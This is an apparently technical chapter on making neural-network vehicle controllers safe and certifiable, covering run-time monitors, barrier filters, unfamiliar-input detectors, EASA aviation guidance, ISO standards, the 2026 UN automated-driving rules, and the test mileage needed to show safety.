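The guarantee holds only at the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for bearing, so if they are evenly spaced, rounding can shift the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. When the aircraft are 10,000 ft apart, that moves the other aircraft's position by almost 800 ft, more than the 500 ft horizontal threshold for a near midair collision. The original tables interpolate scores between grid points, but the Safety Net cannot do this because it has discarded the scores.

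An earlier design by Mathieu Damour and colleagues (2021) avoided the rounding. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers to check the network throughout each box, and stored the boxes that failed. The resulting guarantee covers continuous regions, but only for two fixed speeds and one time to the loss of vertical separation. The networks also took up at least 122 MB. Both designs guarantee agreement with the table, so neither would correct an unsafe entry in it.

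### Monitor, switch and backup

Most vehicles have no table that gives the right command in every state, but *run-time assurance* does not need one. It lets the network control the vehicle until the vehicle is about to reach a state from which a simpler controller could no longer keep it safe, then switches to that controller. Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 under the name Simplex.

In a cruise controller, for example, the monitor measures the car's speed, the gap to the lead car and the closing speed, and the backup controller brakes fully. The switching condition comes from the barrier in the section on closed-loop proofs, which gives the smallest gap from which full braking still keeps the required distance, assuming that the lead car holds its speed. Ten times a second, the monitor checks whether full braking would still keep that distance after one more period of the worst command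 the network could give. If it would, the network keeps control. Otherwise, the backup brakes until the car is well clear of the limit, because switching back at the limit would make control alternate rapidly between the network and the backup.

Suppose the car travels at 30 m/s and closes on the lead car at 20 m/s. Each uncertainty makes the monitor switch earlier.

| What the monitor allows for | Gap at which it must switch |
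|---|---|
| Braking at 5 m/s² starts at once | 68.9 m |
| The network first accelerates at 3 m/s² for 0.1 s | 72.1 m |
| The brakes also deliver only 4 m/s² | 81.4 m |
| The sensor may also overstate the gap by 2 m | 83.4 m |

The last monitor brakes about 0.7 seconds before the first. It would interrupt a network that was going to change lanes safely at a gap of 75 metres. The monitor would need an even larger gap if it also accounted for the lead car braking.

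The F-16 fighter already has a safeguard of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares that path with a terrain map. If the recovery is about to become impossible, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The US Air Force began using it in 2014, and by 2019 it had saved eight pilots in seven confirmed incidents.

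In 2022 and 2023, learned controllers flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in 21 test flights that included mock dogfights against a crewed aircraft. Safety pilots on board never had to use their switch to take over during the dogfights. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, this would show only that the chance of a takeover was below about 13% per flight.

Automatic emergency braking is an external safeguard for a human driver. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with both this braking and a collision warning struck the vehicle ahead half as often as cars without them.

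### Filtering commands with a barrier

A switch gives the network full control until the last moment, and then none. A *barrier-function filter* instead makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the vehicle safe. Aaron Ames and colleagues proposed such filters for cruise control in 2014. If $s$ is the distance to spare before the barrier's limit, the filter lets $s$ shrink only in proportion to what is left:

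$$\dot s\ \ge\ -\alpha s .$$

In the cruise example, with full braking of 5 m/s², a closing speed $w$ above 7 m/s and an acceleration $u$, the barrier gives $\dot s=-w(1+u/5)$. The filtered command is therefore

$$u=\min\left(u_{\text{network}},\ 5\left(\frac{\alpha s}{w}-1\right)\right).$$

With $\alpha=1$ per second, a closing speed of 20 m/s and 10 metres to spare, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. If the network already brakes that hard, the filter changes nothing. With no distance to spare, the car must brake at 5 m/s², the most its brakes can provide.

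The constant $\alpha$ sets how cautious the filter is. At this closing speed, the filter first stops the network from holding its speed when there are 20 metres to spare if $\alpha=1$, or 40 metres if $\alpha=0.5$. A lower value makes the braking gentler but also blocks some actions that would have been safe. For a plant with several commands, the filter must solve a small optimisation problem at every step instead of using one formula. It also needs an extra margin because it updates only ten times a second.

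Andrew Singletary and colleagues reported flight tests of a related filter in 2022. The filter ran on a 10-gram computer and kept a human-piloted racing drone inside a virtual fence at speeds above 100 km/h. Away from the fence, the pilot's commands passed through unchanged. The method does not depend on where the commands come from, so it would apply equally to commands from a neural network.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

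If a monitor gets its distance and speed measurements from a perception network, engineers may add a detector that warns when an image is unlike the training data. The detector computes a familiarity score, such as the network's confidence in its top prediction, and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using held-out familiar images, for example so that 5% of them cause false alarms. They can't set the miss rate the same way because they don't have a representative sample of all unfamiliar images.

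In 2018 Shiyu Liang and colleagues tested a detector called ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier. At a false alarm rate of 5%, ODIN missed 4.3% of unfamiliar images from one dataset, while using the classifier's confidence alone missed 34.7%. They tuned ODIN on examples of unfamiliar images, so the result overstates how well it would detect unexpected inputs in operation. In 2020 Weitang Liu and colleagues reported that a newer score missed an average of 33% across six sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 51% for confidence alone.

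Even the best of these figures is far from what a vehicle needs. At ten images a second, a 5% false alarm rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour. If one image in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 500 is real. Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar images. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably in general without assumptions about what they look like.

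Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error, because a network may handle a strange-looking road correctly or misread an ordinary one. For controllers with a few measured inputs, a range check finds every out-of-range value without false alarms, but it accepts unfamiliar combinations of in-range values.

### When a safeguard is enough

Some engineers correctly argue that if a verified monitor stops every dangerous command, nobody needs to prove anything about the network or predict what it will do. Safety Nets come close to meeting this condition at their grid points, because the program can identify the exact grid point, a correct answer is always available, and using it has almost no drawback. These conditions rarely hold for a moving vehicle.

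The monitor needs accurate information about the true state. If it uses the same camera network as the controller, it will miss the same cars. A second sensor helps less than multiplying the failure rates suggests. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 10% of cars in fog and none otherwise, and fog is present 1% of the time. Each misses 0.1% of cars overall, and multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of one in a million. But fog affects both sensors at once, so the actual rate is one in 10,000, even if their misses in fog are independent.

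A safe fallback also has to exist in every state the monitor allows. In the unstable plant with limited commands from the section on closed-loop proofs, no controller can recover from a deviation above 10, so a monitor has to act before that point. If another car suddenly cuts in a few metres ahead and brakes, even immediate full braking may not prevent a collision. Stopping is a reasonable last resort for a slow delivery robot but is dangerous in a motorway lane, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

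If a safeguard intervenes often, the backup controller limits how well the vehicle performs. Interventions can also cause crashes, such as a rear-end collision after sudden braking. Suppose a network alone would crash once in 1,000 hours, and a safeguard prevents 99% of these crashes, leaving one in 100,000 hours. If the safeguard also brakes needlessly once an hour, and one in 10,000 of these events causes a crash, false alarms cause one crash in 10,000 hours, ten times as many as the safeguard fails to prevent.

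Needless braking is a problem. In February 2022, US regulators opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Suppressing false alarms can also be dangerous. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid needless stops.

The network's quality still matters because it determines how often the safeguard has to work. For a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a network that makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours needs a safeguard that fails at most once in a million such errors. By the $3/n$ rule, a test would need 3 million dangerous errors without a safeguard failure to show this. If the network makes a dangerous error only once in 100,000 hours, the safeguard may fail once in 10,000 errors, and the test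 would need only 30,000 errors.

A safeguard used during training can also make the network worse while hiding its failures. In 2022, Nathaniel Hamilton and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with run-time assurance can produce controllers that depend on it. The safeguard prevents crashes during training, so the network doesn't learn from them to keep a safe distance. Engineers can detect this dependence by switching the safeguard off in simulation and counting how often the network fails.

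## Certifying neural networks in aircraft

A manufacturer that wants to use a neural network in an aircraft, with or without a safeguard around it, has to convince an aviation authority that the aircraft will be safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out the evidence it expects in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. EASA calls the paper a first set of objectives and does not guarantee that meeting them will lead to approval. Although the paper is not a regulation, the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects, so applicants can see early what they may have to show.

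EASA classifies AI systems by the human's role. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works with a person and may act under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

### The W-shaped process

Conventional aviation software follows a V-shaped process, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for the learned part, which makes a W:

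1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component, its operational design domain and its data.
2. They collect and label data and divide them into three sets, for training, for comparing candidate networks and for the final test.
3. They train candidates and choose one.
4. They test the chosen network against its requirements.
5. They freeze the weights and convert the network for the aircraft's computer.
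6. They repeat the tests on the converted network.
7. They confirm that the data and tests covered the domain, and that the complete system meets its requirements.

Steps 2 to 4, in the middle of the W, replace the part of the ordinary V in which a programmer would have written and checked the logic.

EASA warns that engineers may need a new, independent test set if the final test reveals a fault and they fix it by retraining. The agency wants the data sets kept strictly separate for critical functions but may tolerate some overlap for less critical ones. If a tenth of the test examples also appeared in training, and the network had memorised them, the test would miss roughly a tenth of the network's errors.

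### Evidence about new data

EASA requires the applicant to propose numerical bounds on how the network will perform on new data (objective LM-04), then check them on the test set (LM-14). This check provides little evidence if the bound is loose, since a bound that allows 90% errors is consistent with almost any test result. Theoretical bounds for large networks are often that loose because they must hold for every setting of the weights. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from the test result (LM-09), which the applicant feeds back into the safety assessment.

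EASA also wants applicants to choose a type of model that is complex enough to fit the task but not so complex that its behaviour depends heavily on the training data. Applicants may pick a simpler, less accurate model if it still meets the requirements, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain and may generalise better. This advice is sound for a controller with a few inputs and plenty of simulated data, but doubtful for neural networks that process camera images, because larger networks often generalise and withstand attacks better.

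One method EASA proposes under objective LM-08 would not detect overfitting. It measures a model's bias as the mean of its error on the training sample, and its variance as the statistical variance of that error. A network that has memorised random labels scores zero on both. Elsewhere EASA recommends held-out data and repeated resampling, which would detect overfitting.

The data must have a known origin, accurate labels and protection against corruption. They must also cover the whole operational design domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", in the words of objective DM-08. Stefani and colleagues, who quote the objective, point out that there is no agreed way to demonstrate this level. In a joint project, EASA and Collins Aerospace divided a domain into subspaces and checked that each held enough examples. Their case study combined only two categories,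 the mission pattern and the operating environment, and they judged the result by looking at the distribution.

### Stability, robustness and requirements

EASA uses "stability" for small disturbances and "robustness" for adverse conditions. To assess the stability of the learning process, applicants examine how the network changes when they replace training examples, add labelling errors or start from different random weights (LM-11). They also show that the trained network is stable, meaning that sensor noise doesn't disrupt its output anywhere in the domain, including the edges and corners (LM-12). Robustness tests cover fog or snow, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs (LM-13).

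Pai proposes to count failures from fragility and failures on ordinary new data against a single limit:

$$R = R_{\text{robustness}} + R_{\text{generalisation}} .$$

He argues that an input that disrupts the network was missing from the description of the domain, much as engineers blame fragility in conventional software on its requirements. A single limit would let engineers openly trade one kind of failure against the other. This works for fog, whose frequency engineers can measure, but it is hard to see what number they would enter for a deliberate attack, which has no natural frequency.

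EASA considers formal proof promising for robustness but describes current methods as limited to local evaluations. This is fair for images but understates what verifiers can do for small networks. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed.

Applicants must also test the network against its written requirements and show that the tests cover all of them (LM-10). This is easiest when a table already gives the right answers. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier certification argument for a Safety Net in which the table is the specification, so showing that the network matches the whole table counts as exhaustive requirements-based verification. They say EASA's guidelines require correct output at every grid point, but they also say Safety Nets exceed those requirements. The second description fits the objectives better, because EASA asks for error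 bounds and measured performance and so evidently expects some errors.

### From the trained network to the flying one

After training, engineers freeze the network by turning the weights into constants and deleting everything used only for training. If a later change might affect the network's behaviour, such as pruning or storing weights in fewer bits, they return to the learning stage to assess it. Applicants state in advance how far the converted network's outputs may differ from the original's. They then verify that the conversion preserved the network's properties, for example by reproducing its test-set results or using formal methods.

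The existing standards for airborne software, custom chips and multicore processors apply to the converted network. EASA notes that graphics processors have complex interference between tasks and sometimes unpredictable timing, which the existing guidance does not address. A network that runs on an ordinary avionics processor avoids this problem, but a large network that processes camera images may not be able to run on one.

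Freezing the network also rules out learning in flight, so this process excludes controllers like the one NASA tested on the F-15. EASA instead expects operators to record data and watch for drift. Engineers can then retrain the network on the ground, but the new version needs testing and approval before it flies.

### What is in force and what is in draft

As of early October 2026, the main documents stand as follows.

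| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | guidance, March 2024 | machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | draft, 3 June 2026 | adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | proposed rules, 10 November 2025 | data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | unpublished draft of an industry standard | supervised learning |
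| FAA roadmap | plan, 2024 | AI in aviation generally |

EASA (2026) took comments on Proposed Issue 3 until 12 August and calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. A network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator can be frozen like any other, so adding reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in flight.

The 2025 notice is the first step towards binding material. EASA wrote it to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the first notice's general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's status paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) lists the first notice but not the second. The first notice also allows "controlled experimentation with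 AI in lower-risk areas", as quoted in AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing ED-324/ARP6983, which would give applicants an agreed process for developing learned components. Valot and colleagues cite it as a draft in open consultation in 2025, and Christensen and colleagues still called it forthcoming in August 2026. The standard's first edition focuses on components trained by supervised learning, with training completed before approval.

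The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed until someone releases a new version, from "learning" systems, which change during operation and need a different kind of assurance. The FAA plans to begin with low-risk uses and build on experience. The roadmap sets priorities but does not list the evidence an applicant would need for a level C or level A function.

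None of these documents yet sets out a settled way to reach the highest assurance levels. In the first edition of its concept paper, in 2021, EASA anticipated restrictions on learned components at levels A and B. Issue 2 applies to unsupervised learning only up to level D, partly because generalisation is harder to demonstrate when the training data have no labels.

This last restriction could leave the detector for unfamiliar inputs with weaker assurance than the network it monitors. EASA wants learned components to detect inputs unlike their training data, and engineers often build such detectors with unsupervised learning. Valot and colleagues plan one for their helicopter weight estimator. They assume level C for the estimator, but the draft industry standard does not cover the detector, and EASA's guidance would accept it only at the less stringent level D.

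### Three demonstrations

The best-documented aviation cases are demonstrations rather than approvals. EASA's September status paper says that industry is exploring AI to assist pilots and air traffic controllers, but its list of recent activities includes no approved airborne network. The concept paper's examples, including a visual landing system and an automatic taxiing system, only partly apply the guidance.

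#### Helicopter weight

Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their total weight. Crews rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, fuel, crew and payload. A better estimate would improve terrain warnings and show how fast mechanical parts are wearing out. Valot and colleagues' recurrent network produces such an estimate at take-off from recorded flight parameters.

Nobody can write down the correct weight for every combination of those parameters, so the requirements are statistical. The network's average error must be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and its estimates must account for over 80% of the variation in true weights. On test data it achieved 1.9% and 84.9%. Valot and colleagues also required 99% confidence that the true figures lie within 5% of the measured ones. They calculated that this requires 1,811 test samples, and they had 2,110.

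These averages could hide a dangerous error. For a helicopter with a maximum weight of 10 tonnes, the average error is 190 kg and the limit is 300 kg. If the weight estimate were wrong by 3 tonnes on one take-off in 1,000, the average would rise by only 3 kg. If that estimate were 3 tonnes too low, a terrain warning system using it might overestimate how well the helicopter could climb. A requirement on the largest error, or on how often errors exceed some limit, would address this risk more directly.

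The stability test is also narrow. It changes the inputs by the smallest step the number format can represent, which checks for rounding problems but not for the sensor noise that EASA describes. The interval bounds on internal values prove that overflow can't occur, but they don't limit the error in the estimated weight.

The project shows how existing rules can accommodate a network. DO-178C already has a category for data that influence a program without being part of its code, and the network's weights, which are stored in a separate file, fit it. Valot and colleagues treat the statistical requirements as ordinary high-level software requirements. They measured execution times against a 1-millisecond limit on two avionics processors, but left the worst-case analysis to a full certification project.

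#### "No Entry" signs

Authorities approve conventional software on the rigour of its development and assign it no failure probability, because programs fail from design errors rather than wear. Pai gives the network in his taxiway camera system both an assurance level and a numerical target, which raises the question of what kind of requirement a network should have. He derives the requirements but does not test a network against them.

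A failure of the alert counts as minor, which corresponds to level D, because the pilot remains the main protection against passing a sign. The system raises the alert if it detects the sign in at least six of the 12 images from an approach. If misses were independent, it would meet the safety target with a miss rate of up to 12.4% per image. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. To show that the measured rate is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, except with probability $\delta$, he uses

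$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.012$, half of the margin, and $\delta=0.001$, this gives 26,393 independent samples.

The 10% figure is not enough by itself, because the misses are not independent. Suppose the network misses every image on 1% of approaches, perhaps those into low sun, and none on the others. Its miss rate per image is 1%, a tenth of the limit, but it fails to warn on one approach in 100, when the target allows one in 5,000. Pai accepts that engineers cannot assume independence when they verify the system, so they also have to count missed warnings over whole approaches.

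Pai leaves robustness and false alarms to later work. He also assumes that the camera works and that nothing else in view resembles the sign. These gaps may be tolerable for a low-severity alert, but they would not be if the same network were connected to the brakes, a function his analysis excludes.

#### Fatigue in wings

*A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez et al., 2025) uses neural networks to predict how many flights a wing component will last before a detectable crack appears. The conventional method simulates the airflow and the resulting stresses for every segment of a mission, then adds up the damage from each load cycle. The networks would give quick estimates alongside this method and reduce the number of simulations.

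Ladrón and colleagues found that a single network for the whole task learned poorly, so they split the task into stages that follow the physics. For flight segments, one network predicts four stresses from six flight parameters and the location on the wing. On the ground, where the fuel weight dominates, a quadratic formula for each location is enough. Two further networks turn average stresses into damage per flight, one for the large cycle between ground and air and the other for gusts and manoeuvres. A final stage computes the fatigue life. The simpler pieces were easier to inspect and also worked better, so in this case making the system more predictable did not make it less accurate.

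The evidence is a statistical comparison of the network's predictions with conventionally calculated fatigue lives at 38 locations on the wing of a tactical aircraft. The conventional calculation assumes that damage from separate load cycles simply adds up, which ignores interactions between loads. If that assumption is wrong for some component, a network that closely matches the calculation will reproduce the error.

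"Certifiable" in the title expresses an aim, and Ladrón and colleagues offer the pipeline as a complement to existing methods. The approval the pipeline needs depends on how engineers use it. EASA's status paper suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but that it needs qualification in proportion to the risk if people rely on the output unchecked. Using the networks to decide which simulations to run first would therefore be easier to get approved than using them to skip simulations.

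### Why the rules favour small, frozen networks

An engineer who wants to meet the objectives at low cost will probably choose a small network. Fewer inputs make it easier to cover the domain with tests, and a network that fits on an ordinary processor doesn't need a graphics processor, for which guidance is missing. Formal proof is also feasible for small networks. Each retraining may require a new test set, which discourages frequent updates.

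EASA also lets applicants restrict a network to the part of the aircraft's operating conditions where its performance meets the requirements. The helicopter estimator marks its output as invalid outside set ranges, which engineers may narrow where data are scarce or the network performs badly. This handles the weakness openly, and the crew can fall back on the pessimistic weight. However, it also means a system can meet every requirement without working in the difficult cases.

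There is a good argument for starting with these restrictions. Airliners are already so safe that a new function can easily do more harm than good, and harm at the rates that matter in aviation is too rare to show up in a trial. Engineers can check most of their claims about a small network with measured inputs. If the network is frozen, investigators can reproduce its exact calculation after something goes wrong. Authorities can relax the restrictions as they gain experience, whereas an accident with a poorly understood system might set back the whole field.

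The objection to these restrictions is that they most limit perception, where a network might prevent accidents that conventional software cannot. A camera system could warn of an aircraft without a transponder or a vehicle on the runway. But no table defines the correct output for its images, and it may need a graphics processor. It would be easiest to approve for use in clear daylight, when the pilot needs it least. EASA says that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not.

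Such systems can still be certified under the rules, because a warning that only supports the pilot is assigned a low severity and therefore faces less strict requirements. Even these requirements can exclude a useful system, because the target limits how often the alert may fail without accounting for the accidents it prevents. For example, if pilots overlook a "No Entry" sign once in 10,000 encounters, a detector that catches 95% of signs, independently of whether the pilot notices them, would reduce unnoticed signs to one in 200,000. The detector would still fall far short of Pai's target, which requires it to catch 99.98%.

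This benefit would disappear if pilots came to rely on the alert and overlooked signs 20 times as often. That seems unlikely for a sign directly in front of the aircraft, but reliance can grow quickly, as it did in the drivers who hit a stationary object after half an hour of smooth automated driving. Heavy reliance would also undermine the minor rating, which depends on the pilot still looking. Simulator trials could measure how much pilots' attention drops when they have the alert. An authority could then make the comparison that matters for safety, between an imperfect detector and the unaided pilot.

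## Approving neural networks in road vehicles

Road authorities have traditionally examined the finished vehicle, whereas aviation authorities examine how a manufacturer developed each important piece of software before the aircraft flies. In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs *type approval*, which means that an authority must check an example of the model against the regulations before the maker may sell copies of it. The United States uses *self-certification*, in which the maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and seek a recall afterwards. Both systems were developed to regulate equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, while the driving test assessed the driver's skill.

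An automated car has no driver to test, so regulators increasingly ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with a single performance figure that every car must reach. The manufacturer breaks a claim such as "the car does not hit pedestrians at unlit crossings" into smaller claims about how far away the camera detects a person, how soon the software brakes and how well the tyres grip a wet road. It must give evidence for each smaller claim and explain why together they establish the larger one. An authority can therefore accept a network without a proof about the network itself, but it risks accepting a well-written argument that depends on an untested claim.

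### Three standards for one network

These arguments take much of their structure from three documents published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken wire, a memory error or a programming mistake. It barely applies when a network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat while the camera, the processor and the code all work as designed, because nothing has malfunctioned.

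ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that case. It concerns harm from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough, or that people foreseeably misuse. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or the dark coat, and sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The hard part is the hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. Engineers can estimate how often new ones will turn up by counting the kinds of event they have seen only once. If they have logged 100,000 unusual events, and 2,000 of these were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about 2,000/100,000, or 2%. The estimate doesn't show how dangerous the new kinds will be.

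ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning. A PAS, or publicly available specification, goes through fewer stages of review than a full ISO standard. Under it, engineers derive safety requirements for the learned part, control its data sets much as they control code, and assemble the results into an assurance argument.

| Property | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
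|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | recommends small, simple software components | no direct limit | justify the choice of model and architecture |
| Overfitting | not covered | look for scenarios missing from the analysis | keep training and test data separate; show that performance generalises |
| Robustness | tolerate hardware and software faults | handle triggering conditions such as glare | tolerate variation in the learned part's inputs |
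| Verifiability | trace code to requirements and measure test coverage | test known scenarios and sample unknown ones | argue from several kinds of evidence |
| Predictability | rate how well people could control a failure | anticipate misuse, including overtrust | consider predictability and explainability; monitor in service |

None of the three sets a maximum error rate for a learned function. ISO 26262 gives a target of fewer than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours for the most critical hardware, but the maker has to choose and defend the corresponding figure for a pedestrian detector.

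### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) backed two rules on automated driving. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page from a vehicle security company, describes them as one technical standard with two legal routes. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Each country writes GTR 26 into its own law and uses either self-certification or approval.

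Regulation 185 was still a draft in the legal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July. It becomes law six months after the notice, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries object. Press reports differ on when the rules take effect, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the date roughly a month after the June vote, which is wrong for Regulation 185. GTR 26 has existed since that vote but does not directly bind carmakers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating it, and must give written notice of the reason if it can't.

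#### The competent and careful driver

Both rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes this as a central principle, but it leaves open how to measure such a driver. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the forum's papers, proposed guidance lets manufacturers explain their own method and does not treat any method as better than the others.

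One method compares the car with a model of a driver. An earlier UN rule for motorway lane keeping, Regulation 157, contains a model that takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and then 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car covers 19 metres in that time. If another car cuts in so close that the model would crash, the rule doesn't require the automated system to avoid the crash. In 2022, the driverless taxi company Waymo published a stricter comparison, using a simulated driver who is never drunk or distracted. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, this driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. A manufacturer can instead check behaviour directly, for example by testing whether the car slows down beside a parked van that could hide a child.

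The choice between a driver model and a behavioural rule affects which trade-offs a maker can accept. The driver model favours fast reactions once a conflict has begun, while the rule favours avoiding the conflict. A maker free to choose may pick the method its system passes most easily.

#### Audits, simulation and monitoring

Because nobody can check every situation a car might meet, the UN rules also examine the manufacturer. It needs a safety management system, audited by the authorities, that sets out who identifies risks, who can stop a release and how reports from the road reach the engineers. The authorities may not be ready to audit the machine learning, though. One reason given in the proposal for a UN working group on AI, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, was that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop learned functions. The group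 now exists, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that its draft risk tables include black-box behaviour, lack of robustness, and overfitting or underfitting. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) gives June 2027 as the new deadline for the group's reference document, so Regulation 185 may take effect before the guidance on auditing neural networks exists.

Testing must combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible. If the simulated camera misses 1% of pedestrians at dusk and the real one misses 3%, a million simulated crossings will give a precise estimate of the miss rate that is about a third of the true rate. Comparing the simulator with track tests can reveal this error, but only for conditions the track can reproduce.

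After approval, the maker must monitor its cars and report safety-related events. Because crashes are rare, regulators are also looking for earlier signs of danger. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested such indicators on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The indicator is useful for spotting trends in a fleet, but the test doesn't show that it would predict the crashes of an automated car, which may keep a perfect distance and fail in some other way.

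When the system can't continue, it must bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition", usually a stop. This safeguard can also cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. The UN group has put off some questions to its next phase of work, including whether a chosen stopping place contributed to a later collision.

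A British paper from September 2026 lists more basic gaps in Regulation 185, including requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that final proposals for amendments are due by January 2029. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

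#### Networks that change after approval

A type approval covers a particular design, so a network that kept learning on the road would come to differ from the one the authority approved. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to check whether each software update affects an approved function. Learning on the road would not trigger this check, because the network's weights would change without anyone releasing an update. Under a draft UN resolution on AI that members discussed in 2023, an update likewise could not significantly change a certified learned function without a new certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

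Some regulators want to stop requiring a new approval for each model update. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed relying instead on an audited "AI management system" that would cover data, training, testing and changes. A good process makes bad updates less likely, but auditing it gives no direct evidence about how the latest network drives.

### Europe, Britain, China and the United States

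The European Union introduced type approval for fully automated vehicles ahead of the UN, through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which was last consolidated in March 2026.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar benchmark to the UN's, a "careful and competent" human driver, and adds its own authorisation, operator licensing and powers over cars in use. Its draft safety principles include predictable behaviour, which is hard to test. A car that brakes for shadows may cause few collisions, but the driver behind can't anticipate its braking. Regulators could count hard braking, or show people short films of the car and ask what it will do next. These measures could disagree, since a smooth manoeuvre can still surprise people.

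In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rule for automated driving would follow the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China published a mandatory standard that August. Detailed tests are easier to apply consistently than a safety case, but a maker that knows the exact scenarios in advance can tune its network on them, which makes them unreliable as a test.

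In the United States, manufacturers still certify their own vehicles. NHTSA has studied how 81 federal safety standards could apply to automated vehicles with unusual designs, but none of those standards is a general test of driving competence. On 31 July 2026 the agency requested comments, due by 31 July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may cover safety management, safety cases and testing. NHTSA's strongest tools are therefore still those it uses after something has gone wrong. Manufacturers must report certain crashes, and the agency can open an investigation that leads to a recall. California and some other states require their own permits.

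### How far a fleet must drive

The most direct evidence that a car drives as safely as a person is a long record without serious harm. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how long. They used the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. With miles in place of trials, the $3/n$ rule gives the death-free distance that would show a lower rate with 95% confidence:

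$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurs, that distance rises to 435 million miles.

Fleets that are safer than human drivers would still often fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A test needs over 10 billion miles to have a reasonable chance of showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers.

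The human death rate also includes crashes involving drunk drivers, who don't meet the standard of a competent and careful driver. These crashes account for roughly 30% of US road deaths. Excluding those deaths, without subtracting the small share of miles driven drunk, lowers the benchmark to about 0.76 deaths per 100 million miles and raises the required distance to 393 million miles.

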